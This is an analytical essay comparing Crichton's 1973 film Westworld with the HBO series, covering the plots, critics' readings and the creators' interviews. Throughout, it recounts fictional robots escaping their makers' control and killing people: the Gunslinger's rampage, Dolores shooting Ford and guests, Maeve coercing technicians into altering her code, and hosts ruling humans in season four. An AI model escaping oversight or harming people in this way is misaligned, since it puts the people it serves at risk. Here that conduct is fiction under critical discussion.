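# From Michael Crichton's Westworld (1973) to the HBO series by Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy

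## The 1973 film: a fault nobody understands and a park nobody closes

The American novelist Michael Crichton wrote and directed the science fiction film *Westworld* for the studio MGM in 1973. Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy based a television series on it for the American channel HBO, which broadcast 36 episodes over four seasons between 2016 and 2022. Both are set in a theme park where humanlike robots play the people of the Old West for paying guests, who may shoot the robots or have sex with them. The robots start killing people in the film when they break down, and in the series when they become conscious, remember what the guests did to them and fight for their freedom.

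Crichton's film is mainly a story of technical failure, in which machines go wrong and people fail to contain them. But as early as 1975, critics were also finding traces of a moral story in it, about beings who can be wronged and who respond to it.

### The plot

The resort, Delos, charges $1,000 a day and has three parts: Medieval World, Roman World and Western World, or Westworld for short. The film opens with a commercial in which a guest just back from Westworld boasts of having shot six people. When the presenter steps in, the man says he thinks they were robots, then that he knows they were. New arrivals hear over the loudspeakers that nothing can go wrong.

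Peter Martin, a Chicago lawyer getting over a break-up, comes to Westworld with John Blane, who has been before. In the saloon a robot gunfighter in black, the Gunslinger (Yul Brynner), insults Peter until Peter shoots it. Peter wonders how he can be sure he won't kill another guest. John tells him to try, and the gun only clicks, because a sensor stops it from firing at anything with a high body temperature. Crews collect the fallen robots at night and technicians repair them. The next morning the Gunslinger is back, and Peter shoots it again. The robot sheriff locks him up for murder, and John breaks him out with dynamite.

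Technicians in an underground control room arrange these adventures. For one guest in Medieval World, they program the queen to be unfaithful to the king and give the Black Knight a weak left side so that the guest will win the next day's duel. Then the robots begin to malfunction. A robot rattlesnake bites John. A serving maid refuses the Medieval World guest, and the Black Knight kills him. The supervisors cut the power, but the robots keep running on their reserves. The control room doors lock, and the people inside suffocate.

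Peter and John have slept off a bar brawl and know nothing of this. John thinks the Gunslinger's next challenge is another game, and the robot shoots him dead. Busk (2016), in *Westworld: Ideology, Simulation, Spectacle*, points out that Crichton never explains why the robots' guns lack the sensor or why they hold live ammunition. The Gunslinger chases Peter through the other two worlds, past dead guests. In the repair room, Peter lies down among the broken robots and passes for one, then throws acid in the Gunslinger's face. Later he sets it on fire. He gives water to a woman chained in a dungeon, and she short-circuits. The charred Gunslinger comes for him once more and collapses, and Peter sits on the dungeon steps with the Delos slogan in his head, "Boy, have we got a vacation for you!"

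### The two staff meetings

The staff discuss the breakdowns twice in the film, which is transcribed in Scraps from the Loft's *Westworld (1973)*. At the first meeting, a supervisor says that from opening day the breakdown rate matched the computers' forecast of 0.3 malfunctions per 24 hours, most of them minor. About six weeks before the meeting, the rate in Roman World rose, then doubled in a week, with "central" faults increasing faster than "peripheral" ones. The staff found and corrected some trouble with humidity control, but the rate kept climbing, and problems began in Medieval World and then in Western World. To the supervisor, this looks like an infectious disease spreading from one area to the next.

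His colleagues are unconvinced. They concede that there may be "superficial similarities", but say the data can be ordered in many ways and find it hard to believe in "a disease of machinery". He answers that these machines are almost as complicated as living organisms and that other computers designed some of them, and he admits that "we don't know exactly how they work".

Later viewers have taken this exchange to describe a computer virus, as KQED's *Missing HBO's 'Westworld'?* (2018) does. Within the story, its importance is more practical: if the faults spread, repairing robots one at a time each night will not stop them, and if nobody knows how the robots work, nobody can vouch for a repaired one. The colleagues question the analogy but offer no other explanation for the figures, and the meeting ends without a decision. In the next scene, a technician orders scrambled eggs, bacon and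 cinnamon toast to his console, and the resort starts up as usual.

The second meeting comes after the snake has bitten John. An examination found no damage, no tampering and "no clue to the malfunction"; the snake's logic circuits had failed to respond. Someone suggests "central mechanism psychosis". Another person proposes closing the resort for a month, and a colleague calls that rash. The person who proposed it objects that a guest has been hurt, but another replies that many parts of Delos are potentially dangerous and that this is part of the appeal.

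They compromise. Delos will announce it is overbooked and take no new guests, and the staff will look after the ones already there. A last doubter says they are in desperate trouble if they cannot keep the guests safe. Someone replies that they can and that "everything's fine."

The compromise makes little sense, because a park too dangerous for new guests is also too dangerous for the guests already inside, who know just as little about the risk. The cover story is overbooking, so nobody warns Peter and John, and John dies because he still thinks he is playing.

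### What the Gunslinger sees

In the second half of the film, Crichton several times shows the world through the Gunslinger's eyes, as a mosaic of coloured blocks. He wanted an effect that did not look like a darkroom trick, and in his own account in *Westworld* he gives his solution as "to show the point of view of a machine, use a machine." The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena asked for nine months and $200,000 to process two minutes of film. John Whitney Jr. did the work in four months for $20,000, and *Westworld* became the first feature film with computer-processed images. The computer needed strong contrast, so for one sequence the crew put Richard Benjamin, who plays Peter, in white clothes, white make-up and white hair spray. Polito (1973), the film's director of photography, writes in *The Cinematography of Westworld* that Benjamin looked as if he had fallen into a barrel of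 flour.

These shots show what the robot can detect, but they give it no memories or motives. The Gunslinger never mentions that Peter has killed it twice, complains about its treatment or talks about what it is. Its few lines are the taunts of a stock gunfighter.

Many viewers have still supplied a motive. While promoting the series, Nolan called the film's Gunslinger an "unstoppable android hellbent on vengeance". Yet a more mundane explanation fits its behaviour equally well, which is that it was built to pick gunfights and has stopped losing them. Busk makes a similar point about all the robots, which go wrong by functioning too well and give the guests the real danger that Delos had only pretended to sell them.

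### What Crichton said he was doing

Crichton traced the idea to two visits. At the Kennedy Space Center he watched astronauts in training and concluded that "they were really being trained to be machines", with responses and even heartbeats as predictable as possible. At Disneyland he saw a mechanical Abraham Lincoln get up every fifteen minutes to deliver the Gettysburg Address. He told *American Cinematographer* in November 1973 that he wanted to play with a situation in which the usual line between person and machine blurs.

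Much of the film follows from that. Peter keeps asking which of the people around him are robots, survives by imitating one, and at the end still cannot tell that the woman in the dungeon is a machine. None of this is a warning against technology. On the same page, Crichton describes zip codes as a small concession people make to machines, and does not think anyone feels much threatened by them.

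In Compute!'s *Michael Crichton* (1985), a magazine interview about a computer game he had designed, Crichton later complained that everyone remembered Brynner's robot running amok and forgot the scene in which people discuss whether to shut the resort. "I think the movie was as much about that decision as anything," he said, adding that the staff "just didn't think it was really going to happen." He also rejected the idea that technology is an outside force attacking people. He argued that people make technology, that it shows how they think, and that when cars won't brake, it is because people did not design them properly.

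Crichton's 1985 account is partly hindsight. The scene he had in mind takes up about fifteen lines of the transcript, while the chase takes up most of the last part of the film. In his introduction to the published screenplay, which Reactor's *Westworld* (2026) quotes at length, he was more modest, writing that the film "was not intended to be profound" and that the clear goal was entertainment. Still, the scene is in the film, and the deaths follow from what the staff decide in it.

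### The critics of 1973 to 1975

Some of the first reviewers wanted a better reason for the killings. Vincent Canby of the *New York Times* thought the film was a creditable directing debut, but complained that the screenplay explained the robots' rebellion only as an epidemic of "central mechanism psychosis". Gene Siskel gave it three stars out of four and found the first half exciting but the second an illogical chase.

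Canby was right that the film never explains the fault. He was a little unfair about the phrase, which in the transcript is a clinical-sounding guess, put as a question by someone who has just heard that the examination found nothing. A diagnosis would have weakened the story, since staff who could name the fault could presumably have fixed it. Kali Wallace, in the Reactor essay, loves that the film never reveals the cause and would have preferred more about the company's callousness.

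Mead and Applebaum's essay *Westworld* (1975), published in the film journal *Jump Cut*, is mainly about the company. They argue that the first half of the film shows that the trouble comes from a business that sells degrading fantasies for profit and stays open after dangerous malfunctions to protect its economic health. In their view, the film then abandons this explanation. It treats the faults as a kind of natural epidemic and the managers as innocent victims along with the guests, and it is reduced to a good man fighting an evil machine. They call the film's analysis "confused" and compare its audience to a punch press operator who beats his machine with a wrench.

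Part of this goes beyond the dialogue, since nobody in either meeting, as transcribed, mentions money. The staff may well have it in mind, given the price of a stay and the story about overbooking, but they express confidence instead. The complaint about the ending is harder to answer. The supervisors die because of their own shutdown, and nobody in the film then asks who was responsible. SF Encyclopedia's *Westworld* is harsher, and holds that Crichton treats the machine as "guilty before charged" while Delos is never held to account.

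Four decades before the series, Mead and Applebaum also found a moral story in the film that the technical-failure frame leaves out. Real actors play the robots, and the guests enjoy themselves only once they half believe that they are dealing with people. Peter is embarrassed at first in the brothel, but afterwards declares that "this place is really fun". Mead and Applebaum therefore call the robots "less-than-human humans". They compare the ridged finger joints and odd eyes that give the robots away to the physical marks that racists fasten on, and they read the story as one of oppression, revolt and suppression, with the audience on the side of the suppressors. This reading depends on what the audience sees and feels, because no robot in the film ever says that it has been wronged.

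### Overconfidence

Stefano Bigliardi reviews this criticism and much else in *We Don't Know Exactly How They Work* (2019), an article named after the supervisor's line. He asks what the film warns against and finds every answer incomplete. If the target is capitalism, the absence of an owner or a board meeting is odd, and the colleagues who overrule the supervisor seem to him "more unconvinced than profit driven". If the target is complicated technology as opposed to simple nature, it is odd that the supervisor compares the robots to living organisms. Treating the film as a revenge story also leads back to the social reading, since the robots must have had something to resent.

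His own answer is a secular form of hubris, the Greek word for overreaching pride. He defines it as a mismatch between what people think they can do and what they can do, and in particular as the belief that one understands a thing completely and can therefore control it completely. People can fall into it without being arrogant, whenever they wrongly think they know enough. He does not want anyone to give up on machines. He holds that knowledge comes in degrees, and that the mistake is to treat the present degree as sufficient. FictionMachine's *Have we got a vacation for you* (2017) had taken much the same view in plainer terms, blaming designers and executives who do sloppy work and assume that it will hold.

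This reading fits the second meeting very well. The staff have heard that nobody knows exactly how the robots work, they have examined the snake and found nothing, and they still promise to keep the guests safe. It also fits the control room scene, where the staff turn off the power without working out what else runs on it. The reading is weaker when Bigliardi extends it to the robots, which he also calls overconfident, because the Gunslinger in the film has no opinion of itself that could be wrong.

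The 1973 film's story of technical failure already includes a human failure. The cause of the breakdowns is never explained, but the audience watches the staff decide to keep the park running. On this account, the staff fail the guests. No character asks whether anyone at Delos has also wronged the Gunslinger, which has been shot, repaired and sent out to be shot again.

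## What Nolan and Joy said they changed, and why

Nolan and Joy explained their changes mostly in interviews around the premiere in October 2016 and after the first season. They were promoting the series and had good reason to make every choice sound planned. Still, their accounts were largely consistent, and they sometimes admitted that the result had surprised them.

### How the series began

The idea for the series came from the producer and director J.J. Abrams, who had worked with Nolan on *Person of Interest*. Nolan told Yarm (2016), in *Western Union the Couple Behind HBO's WestWorld*, a WIRED interview, that Abrams had discussed a remake with Crichton 23 years earlier but couldn't work out how to do it. Two decades later, Abrams decided that the film was hard to remake partly because it contained so many ideas, and that those ideas would fill a series. He called Nolan and Joy in 2013.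 According to GamesBeat's *Westworld raises uncomfortable questions about A.I., VR, and video games*, which reports a press briefing held just before the premiere, he also suggested that they consider the robots' perspective. Crichton had died in 2008, and this account of his talk with Abrams comes second-hand from Nolan.

Nolan had seen the film as a boy in England. In November 2016 he joked on the radio programme Fresh Air, in NPR's *'Westworld' Creators Explore The 'Dark Thrills' Of The Digital Age*, that the Gunslinger still gave him "nightly panics". Joy had never seen it, so she started from Crichton's premise rather than his scenes. She told the film magazine Empire after the first season that she deliberately avoided it until they were well into writing the pilot, because they wanted to build the world from the ground up. Winter Is Coming's *Westworld showrunners tease a fresh start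 for season 3* (2018) quotes Nolan describing the two of them alone in a room during that period, thinking about what Crichton had been thinking and trying to build on it.

### The hosts become the protagonists

The series calls its humanlike robots "hosts". Nolan and Joy told Entertainment Weekly in 2016 that they wanted to "turn the original movie inside-out" and make the hosts the protagonists, as *Westworld Producers On Making The Androids The Protagonists* reports. Abrams had only suggested considering the hosts' side. Nolan said in SlashFilm's *'Westworld' Creators Jonathan Nolan And Lisa Joy* that they ran "a country mile" with the suggestion.

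Nolan had already spent five years on *Person of Interest*, whose machine was an intelligence without a body that its builders developed in secret. In the summer of 2016 he told the entertainment site Assignment X that the hosts were the opposite. Their makers wanted them only as lifelike as the job required, and not smarter than people, so their consciousness is "almost an accident". In Crichton's film, the supervisor also admits that people don't know exactly how the machines work. Nolan and Joy kept that idea and told the story from the machines' point of view.

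While editing, Nolan and Joy saw how easily viewers could lose interest in the hosts' side of the story. The crew used small visual effects to slow the hosts' blinks and reactions and make them look a little less human. When the effects went too far, Nolan said, people watching the episodes stopped caring about Dolores, a rancher's daughter (Evan Rachel Wood), and Maeve, who runs the brothel (Thandie Newton). Joy met the same reaction even without the effects. She found some scenes tragic, but people she liked asked her why it mattered, since the staff would wipe the hosts' memories and put them back in the park the next day. She and Nolan then adjusted the series to overcome that resistance.

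Nolan thought this showed that he and Joy were right to start with the hosts. I think it shows less about the hosts themselves, because nobody can tell from a slower blink whether Dolores can suffer.

​ The viewers' sympathy depended on the faces of human actors, much as Mead and Applebaum had argued about the film.

### Forgetting by design

Each host follows a loop, a scripted routine that it repeats until the staff wipe its memory. Nolan told Yarm that this obliviousness makes the hosts great protagonists, and compared them with the hero of *Memento*, his brother Christopher's 2000 film about a man who cannot form new memories. The hosts have a similar amnesia, except that somebody built it into them. The brothers had argued about telling *Memento* backwards, which Christopher wanted to do because it left the audience as lost as the hero.

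Nolan and Joy therefore tried to show viewers only what a host would know. In an October 2016 interview with the film site Collider, Joy said they had mostly limited the audience to the "same aperture" as the hosts. The pilot seems to break this rule by going behind the scenes with Bernard, the head of programming (Jeffrey Wright). Nolan explained in Empire that Bernard is a host too, although neither he nor the audience knows it yet.

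Crichton built his suspense by letting the audience know more than Peter and John. Viewers of the series know too little, and have to work out along with the hosts what is being done to the hosts and even when, since the hosts cannot tell a memory from the present.

This made the series hard to follow, and Nolan has never apologised for that. The A.V. Club's *Jonathan Nolan still wants to finish Westworld* reports that in 2024, after HBO had cancelled the series, he told The Hollywood Reporter that he was proud of the work and still wanted to finish the story. In the same interview, which Gizmodo also quotes, he said that if the "lesson" was to ease back on complexity or weirdness, he did not want to learn it.

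### The park as a video game

Nolan and Joy modelled the park on open-world video games, in which players roam a large map and choose what to do. In a 2016 VICE interview, *How the Creators of ‘Westworld’ Built a Violent World of Robot Cowboys*, Nolan mentioned *Skyrim* and *Red Dead Redemption*. He was interested in how to write a story when the player decides how moral the hero is, and in the non-player characters, which the software controls. He said the villagers in *Skyrim* go on with their lives whether or not the player is there.

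He and Joy designed the hosts as characters of this sort. Dolores, the friendly rancher's daughter, shows newcomers around, a bounty hunter guides them, and a comic rogue leads them into mischief. None of the hosts is supposed to have an adventure of their own. Nolan also wanted a bigger park. He described Crichton's Westworld to Collider as basically "a little Western backlot", and wanted one so large that a guest would never reach the end of it, with dozens or even hundreds of storylines.

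Nolan also used video games to explain the guests' cruelty. He told the press briefing that the park was no more sadistic than watching friends play *Grand Theft Auto*, a crime game in which players can run over pedestrians. Joy played it for research and stopped at the stop signs. She told Collider that such games encourage players to enjoy themselves without guilt, and that she wanted the audience to ask whether people should be playing this way.

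The comparison with video games partly excuses the guests. Someone who runs over a pedestrian in *Grand Theft Auto* hurts nobody, and a guest who thinks Dolores is the same kind of thing is mistaken about what she is before doing anything cruel. Nolan accepted that games differ from the hosts when he told Collider that nobody feels bad about turning off a games console at night. He expected that to get "a lot weirder" over the next ten or twenty years.

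The series also changed the guns to suit the players. The guns in Crichton's film had a heat sensor that kept guests safe from one another but spoiled the illusion. In SlashFilm's *Find Out What 'Westworld' Lets Jonah Nolan Do*, Nolan explained that the series puts the safeguard in the bullets instead, so a guest who gets shot feels an impact and a sting. He also told Assignment X that the hosts have a "Good Samaritan reflex" and will gently steer a drunken guest away from a cliff without stepping out of the story.

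### The West without its usual hero

Joy had her own reasons for changing the story's perspective. She told Complex, in *Still Have No Idea What 'Westworld' Is About?* (2016), that she sometimes found it hard to connect with the heroes of Westerns and wanted a perspective other than that of "the lone male hero". International Business Times' *‘Westworld’ Spoilers* quotes her objection, from the Collider interview, that people usually tell the tale of the West through "the rugged men who conquered it".

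She saw two reversals in the series. The characters a Western normally treats as the sidekick, the damsel in distress or the sassy madam get histories and fears of their own, and they are also the park's robots. The square-jawed gunslinger "is just a robot", there for the guests to shoot or fall in love with.

Crichton had built his film around Western clichés, such as the saloon shoot-out, for a different purpose. He said he wanted the audience to half remember them and wonder what it would be like to be an actor in an old movie. His story therefore follows two men who get to play the hero. The women around them are mostly machines with a few lines each, and Joy gave the leading parts to characters like these.

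### The man in black

The Man in Black (Ed Harris), the most frightening figure in the series, dresses like the film's robot Gunslinger but is a human guest. Nolan called him the "ne plus ultra" guest, an expert-level player who has been coming for thirty years and knows everything about the park. Harris told reporters in 2016 that the man had not worn black on his first visit, but had found something violent in himself that ordinary life had kept down, and had built up the persona over the years.

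The first season follows a decent young guest named William (Jimmi Simpson), and viewers eventually learn that he is the Man in Black, decades earlier. In *Art of Darkness*, a 2017 interview for emmy magazine, Nolan told Farmer that he and Joy wanted to break the audience's hearts with this transformation.

After the swap, the villain can be dangerous without a malfunction. The Gunslinger becomes dangerous when the park's safeguards fail. The Man in Black can terrorise the hosts for thirty years while the park runs as its owners intend, because the safeguards let him shoot the hosts and stop them from seriously hurting him.

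### A darker view of people

Nolan and Joy had meant to portray the guests more kindly. Nolan told Farmer that they had at first hoped to show some good experiences in the park, but that as they wrote from the hosts' perspective, "everything tilted a little darker". At the 2016 briefing he had given a more practical reason, that even ten hours left no time for everything. At the same briefing, Joy said that the early episodes do include a family out for a walk and a woman who has come to test her mettle, but she called them interludes.

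The series' gloom about people probably comes largely from telling the story from the hosts' viewpoint. A family that walks past Dolores and admires the view gives her nothing to remember or resist, while a guest who attacks her changes her story. Writers who follow the hosts will naturally spend most of their time on the worst guests, whatever the rest are like. But Nolan's own view of people also contributed. He told Complex before the premiere that the series came from "not thinking human beings are wonderful".

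When Empire asked what the series says about society, Nolan answered "Nothing good". Joy, who was more hopeful, disagreed. Her example was Robert Ford, the park's co-creator (Anthony Hopkins), who has already changed his own mind about the hosts when he declares that people cannot change.

### What they credited to Crichton

Despite these changes, Nolan repeatedly praised Crichton's foresight. He told Farmer that Crichton had a "particular genius" for seeing where technology was taking people, and that the film had too little time to explore it. On Fresh Air, he singled out the idea of robots that serve people's fantasies, which he thought anticipated open-world games.

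Some of Nolan's dates are wrong. He told Entertainment Weekly that Crichton wrote the film before the first video game existed, and told VICE that games "literally didn't exist" at the time. But programmers at MIT had written *Spacewar!* by 1962, and Atari released *Pong* in 1972, a year before the film came out. He was more accurate when he told Collider that *Pong* was the state of the art, and when he said on Fresh Air that open-world games "barely existed".

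Nolan told Yarm that the first computer virus did not appear in the wild until 1974. Whether that is right depends on what counts as a virus. An experimental program called Creeper was already moving between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, in 1971, so Crichton did not imagine spreading software before anyone had made it. If a virus has to spread among ordinary users' machines, the usual first example is Elk Cloner, which infected Apple II computers in 1982, and Crichton was further ahead than Nolan gave him credit for. Nolan had set out to retell the film from the robots' side, but his favourite proof of Crichton's genius was its most technical idea, the supervisor's speech about faults that spread from robot to robot.

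## How the series turns a software fault into suffering and revolt

The first season, like the trouble in Crichton's film, starts with technicians looking for a fault. Robert Ford has sent some of the hosts a software update that gives them reveries, small gestures drawn from memories that the staff have wiped. A wiped memory stays in the host, but the host can't reach it until the update restores some of that access.

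### The staff look for a bug

In the first episode, the host who plays the town sheriff malfunctions. Bernard traces the problem to errors in the reverie code and suggests leaving the update in the other hosts so that his team can study it. That night a bandit named Walter turns on his own gang. Theresa Cullen, who runs the park's operations, orders all the updated hosts in for checks, and the staff bring forward a scripted massacre so that the guests won't notice. Delos also hid its trouble in the film, using a story about overbooking.

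One of the recalled hosts is Peter Abernathy, who plays Dolores's father. He has found a guest's photograph of the outside world and cannot make sense of it. When Ford questions him, he quotes Shakespeare and vows revenge on his creator. The staff put him in storage and give his part to another host. But he has already whispered a line from *Romeo and Juliet* to Dolores: "These violent delights have violent ends."

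Dolores tells the staff that she doesn't know what it means and would never hurt a living thing. They clear her for work, and the next morning she kills a fly on her neck. In TVLine's *Westworld EPs Dish Dolores' Decision, Ford's Plan, Other Parks And Season 2* (2016), Joy said that flies were the only creatures in the park that nobody had programmed, and called the slap "a harbinger of things to come".

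The third episode shows the first host behavior that a bug alone can't explain. Bernard and his colleague Elsie Hughes review the footage of Walter's rampage and find that all six of the hosts he killed had killed him in the past. Marcel Kuijsten took this as a sign of autobiographical memory in his episode-by-episode commentary, *Westworld & The Bicameral Mind* (Julian Jaynes Society, 2016). The bug explains why Walter could remember, but a random fault would hardly have picked out those six hosts. His choice of victims makes sense only as a response to what he remembered.

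Maeve has begun to have visions of the repair rooms and of a gunshot wound that has left no scar. In the fourth episode she gets the outlaw Hector Escaton to help her cut into her belly, and they find a bullet, which is physical proof that she was shot. The technicians had mended her skin and wiped her memory of the shooting but left the bullet in.

By the seventh episode, Theresa and Charlotte Hale, who represents the board, are using the glitch to try to force Ford out of the company. They rig a demonstration in which the reveries appear to make hosts violent, and the company fires Bernard for releasing untested code. Bernard tells Theresa he now believes that hosts learn to depart from their programming by recalling earlier runs of their stories. "Out of repetition comes variation," he says, in dialogue that the Julian Jaynes Society quotes.

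The finale reveals that Ford wrote the update deliberately to help the hosts, above all Dolores, become conscious, and that he hid this purpose from his colleagues. In Crichton's film, by contrast, nobody knows why the machines changed.

### The bicameral mind and the maze

Ford's late partner, Arnold Weber, had tried to make the hosts conscious before the park opened. He took his method from the American psychologist Julian Jaynes, who argued in *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976) that humans were not conscious in the modern sense until about 3,000 years ago. *They Were Noble Automatons Who Knew Not What They Did* (Moore, 2021) explains how Jaynes thought people functioned before then.

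"Bicameral" means having two chambers. On Jaynes's account, one part of the mind made decisions and the other followed them, and neither was conscious. People handled routine situations by habit. In new situations, the right side of the brain sent a command to the left, which the person heard as the voice of a god. This arrangement held early farming societies together for some 7,000 years, until growing populations and the invention of writing weakened the voices. People then began to experience their decisions as their own. Jaynes saw the change in Homer, where gods direct the heroes of the *Iliad* but Odysseus makes many more of his own decisions in the later *Odyssey*.

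This idea has an obvious appeal for people writing about robots, because a host's loop is a habit and the staff control hosts by speaking to them. Arnold let the hosts hear their programming as a voice in their heads and hoped that their own voice would eventually take over. In *The Trippy Theory of Consciousness at the Heart of Westworld*, Dahl (2016) describes the central idea as being that consciousness begins when a being stops believing the voice is a god's and recognises it as its own.

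Arnold first pictured consciousness as a pyramid, with memory at the bottom, then improvisation, then self-interest, and a top level he never filled in. Later he decided it was a journey inward and drew a maze instead. According to the Julian Jaynes Society, the maze's centre stands for the inner space in which a host can reflect on itself. The Man in Black spends the whole season looking for the maze as if it were a secret last level of the game, until Ford tells him it was never meant for him.

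Few scholars accept Jaynes's history. Moore calls the theory important "if flawed". He reports an early objection from the philosopher Ned Block that the ancients probably had minds like ours but described them differently. Bruce Rowe pointed out that the evidence comes mostly from the Near and Middle East. Daniel Dennett was more sympathetic, and thought consciousness might well have emerged recently, under social pressure. Ford admits that scientists rejected the theory as an account of the human mind, but thinks it could still serve as a plan for an artificial one. This defence is reasonable because a robot could work as Jaynes described even if ancient people did not.

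Block's objection is harder to reconcile with the story. If the hosts are like his ancients, Dolores had a mind from the beginning and lacked only a way of understanding it, so the guests were wronging her long before she reached the centre of the maze. Jaynes also defines consciousness narrowly, tying it to decision and will, and a creature could presumably be in pain without being able to reflect on it.

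### Dolores

Dolores is the oldest host still working in the park, and Arnold tested his ideas on her. He came to believe that guests would abuse the hosts and that the park must not open. When he could not prevent the opening any other way, he merged Dolores with Wyatt, a killer from a planned storyline, and had her shoot the other hosts, then him, then herself. The park opened anyway, and Dolores forgot all of this.

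Soon afterwards the young William visits and falls in love with Dolores. His companion, Logan, cuts her open to show him that she is a machine. William keeps coming back, hoping she will remember him, but she never does because the staff have wiped her memory. Thirty years later, as the Man in Black, he kills Teddy, the host who plays her sweetheart, and drags her away from her family's house.

In the third episode, a bandit pulls Dolores into the barn. She gets hold of his gun, but her programming prevents her from firing it. Then she sees the Man in Black in the bandit's place, hears a voice tell her to "kill him", and shoots. She also remembers dying from a bullet in the stomach, which helps her avoid one this time and escape. Her memory gets her past the safeguard, but as far as she can tell, the order to shoot comes from someone else. The Julian Jaynes Society compares her to a hero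 of the *Iliad*, who cannot think a crisis through and obeys a voice instead.

In the finale, the Man in Black beats Dolores and demands to know where the centre of the maze is, and her memories of Arnold's death return. Ford leaves her the gun with which she killed Arnold and tells her that what she does next is up to her. She imagines a conversation with Arnold and realises she has been talking to herself. That evening Ford presents his new story to the Delos board at a party in the park. Dolores shoots him in the back of the head, then starts shooting the guests.

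### Fault or act

Despina Kakoudaki, a scholar whom Bigliardi discusses, thinks that Crichton's film plays on the distinction between action and intention. The killings may be only a malfunction, but they affect an audience as a robot revolt would, and they stir old fears of racial uprising and class war. Nobody in the film can tell whether the Gunslinger intends anything by its actions.

Dolores can be judged on more than the shootings, because she also knows what she is and remembers who hurt her. She killed both founders with the same gun. She shot Arnold on his orders, with a personality he had installed. Nolan told TVLine after the finale that killing Ford, "as opposed to what happened with Arnold", was a choice. If he is right, she carried out both killings but intended only Ford's.

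Arnold's death was not a malfunction either, since it went as he had planned. Theresa's death in the seventh episode also goes to plan, in this case Ford's. He tells her that the hosts are spared anxiety and guilt and are therefore "free, here, under my control", and then has Bernard kill her. Bernard does not want to, and Ford afterwards wipes his memory of it. A host can therefore kill someone while working perfectly and without any intention of its own. So if killing Ford was not Dolores's own act, it is more likely that she was obeying him than that she malfunctioned.

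"Malfunction" is the owner's word for a machine that has stopped doing what its owner wants, and a machine with reasons of its own might also stop. Delos could accurately log the shooting at the party as the worst malfunction in its history even if Dolores did it on purpose.

The other hosts at the party are harder to judge. A crowd of retired hosts from cold storage comes out of the woods to join the attack. Joy told TVLine that they "certainly aren't as immediately present as Dolores". Somebody has woken them and sent them there, and most of them may intend no more than the Gunslinger did.

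### Ford's plan and Maeve's train

Ford arranged almost everything about the revolt. He wrote the update, left Dolores the gun, invited the victims and announced the result as his new narrative. Nolan told Farmer that Ford had been guiding the hosts both to their awakening and to "some kind of climactic confrontation". Arnold had wanted to protect the hosts from people, whereas Ford, according to /Film's *'Westworld' Spoiler Review*, wanted to arm them.

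Ford's plan took thirty-five years. When Bernard accuses him of resetting the hosts whenever they showed signs of consciousness, Ford replies that they needed time before they could defend themselves. He also credits Arnold with the insight that suffering makes them conscious. By that reasoning, every assault on Dolores helped to educate her. Ford frees her, but he also kept her in the park to be hurt for longer than any guest has been visiting.

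In TVLine's *Westworld EPs Tackle Burning Finale Q* (2016), the interviewer asked whether Dolores was simply doing what Ford had programmed her to do. Nolan distinguished between "having your actions dictated and having them understood". He said Ford knew his creation well enough to foresee what she would do, but she chose it herself.

The distinction is valid, but it doesn't fully describe Ford's role. A woman may know that her brother is about to resign, and the decision is still his. But Ford did much more than predict. For decades he had controlled what Dolores could remember, and he gave her the weapon and turned his back. Her decision may be real, but he had a large part in it. Nolan was less definite a few months later at PaleyFest, a television festival in Los Angeles. According to Swales, in *Westworld creators answer one of the big questions about Maeve’s free will*, he would not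 say whether Dolores had achieved free will, because it was "more fun" to guess.

He was much surer about Maeve. She wakes up in the repair rooms and bullies two technicians, Felix and Sylvester, into raising her intelligence and lowering her loyalty. She learns to command other hosts and fights her way towards the train that leaves the park. Bernard tells her that someone programmed her to want to escape. Gizmodo Australia notes that the next step in her program was "Mainland Infiltration". Maeve refuses to believe him and boards the train. Then she sees a mother and daughter, and gets off to look for the girl who was her own daughter in an earlier role.

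Bernard tells Maeve that she has a script, and viewers see her stop following it. The episode doesn't show whether something else in her code sent her back, so viewers have only Nolan's word that nothing did. His account became more definite over time. In December 2016 he told TVLine that this was "potentially the first real choice" of her life, and at PaleyFest the following March he called it "really the first decision she's ever made". "The moment she gets off the train, that's her," he told Farmer, explaining that the crew had saved hand-held camerawork for the moment when a host comes alive and first used it when Maeve decides to leave the train.

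Viewers can see the change of camera on screen, but it is a comment by the director, much like a change in the music. It shows what Nolan thinks of Maeve's decision and adds no evidence about her programming.

A Delos writer invented Maeve's relationship with her daughter, but this counts against Maeve's freedom less than it seems to. People do not choose whom they love from a neutral starting point either, and Maeve knows exactly where her feeling came from when she goes back.

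### The light in a host's eyes

Slight effects were enough to make viewers lose sympathy for Dolores. Nolan told NPR that it took only the loss of "a little bit of the light in her eyes". Her memories and injuries stayed the same, so viewers' sympathy or indifference is weak evidence of whether a host has a mind.

The park's staff depend on that indifference. Joy told Farmer that the technicians dehumanise the hosts by keeping them naked in the laboratory, so that they won't feel bad about patching them up and sending them back. Bernard, by contrast, wears a suit, runs a department and grieves for a son, and his colleagues treat him as a man, although he is also a host.

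Walter's choice of victims and Maeve's bullet are better evidence, because neither depends on how a host looks. They show that the hosts remember real events and act on them, but not that being shot hurt. Nolan and Joy can decide that their characters feel pain, and the actors make it easy to believe.

### Seasons two to four

The Motion Picture Association's *Inside the Epic Finale of Westworld* (2016) quotes Nolan promising that the second season would bring chaos after the control of the first. Dolores leads the revolt and soon uses her makers' methods. She reprograms Teddy against his will because he is too gentle for her war. He cannot live with what she has made him do, and shoots himself. Maeve searches for her daughter, and some of the hosts escape into the Sublime, a digital world where people cannot reach them.

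The series also reveals that Delos has been secretly scanning its guests to copy their minds, and that those minds are quite simple. Ford already suspects this in the first season, when he tells Bernard that the human mind is no "golden benchmark", a line that Science Friday's *Consciousness At The Center Of ‘Westworld’s’ Maze* (2018) quotes. According to Primetimer, Nolan later said that people's loops are the same as the hosts' and "in some ways even smaller".

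Mellor quotes Nolan going further and saying of the second season's finale that "as far as we can tell, free will is an illusion". Nolan cited brain experiments in which a decision shows up "about a millisecond or so" before the person is aware of making it. In Benjamin Libet's experiments of the 1980s the gap was roughly a third of a second, and researchers still disagree about what it means. Nolan's claim that free will is an illusion also conflicts with his earlier statement that Maeve was the first host to show it, unless he meant only that she acted for her own reasons, as people do.

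The third season moves to the outside world, where a computer called Rehoboam predicts and steers people's lives. Dolores works with Caleb Nichols, a human labourer, to bring it down. She has despised human beings for most of two seasons, but she gives up her life to free them, as TheWrap's *‘Westworld’ EPs on Dolores’ Finale Fate, Hale’s New Plan* recounts.

In the fourth season, hosts rule humans instead. A copy of Dolores, in a body that looks like Charlotte Hale's, has infected most of humanity with a parasite spread by flies and uses it to control them. Hosts now visit a city for fun, and the people there live out storylines written for them.

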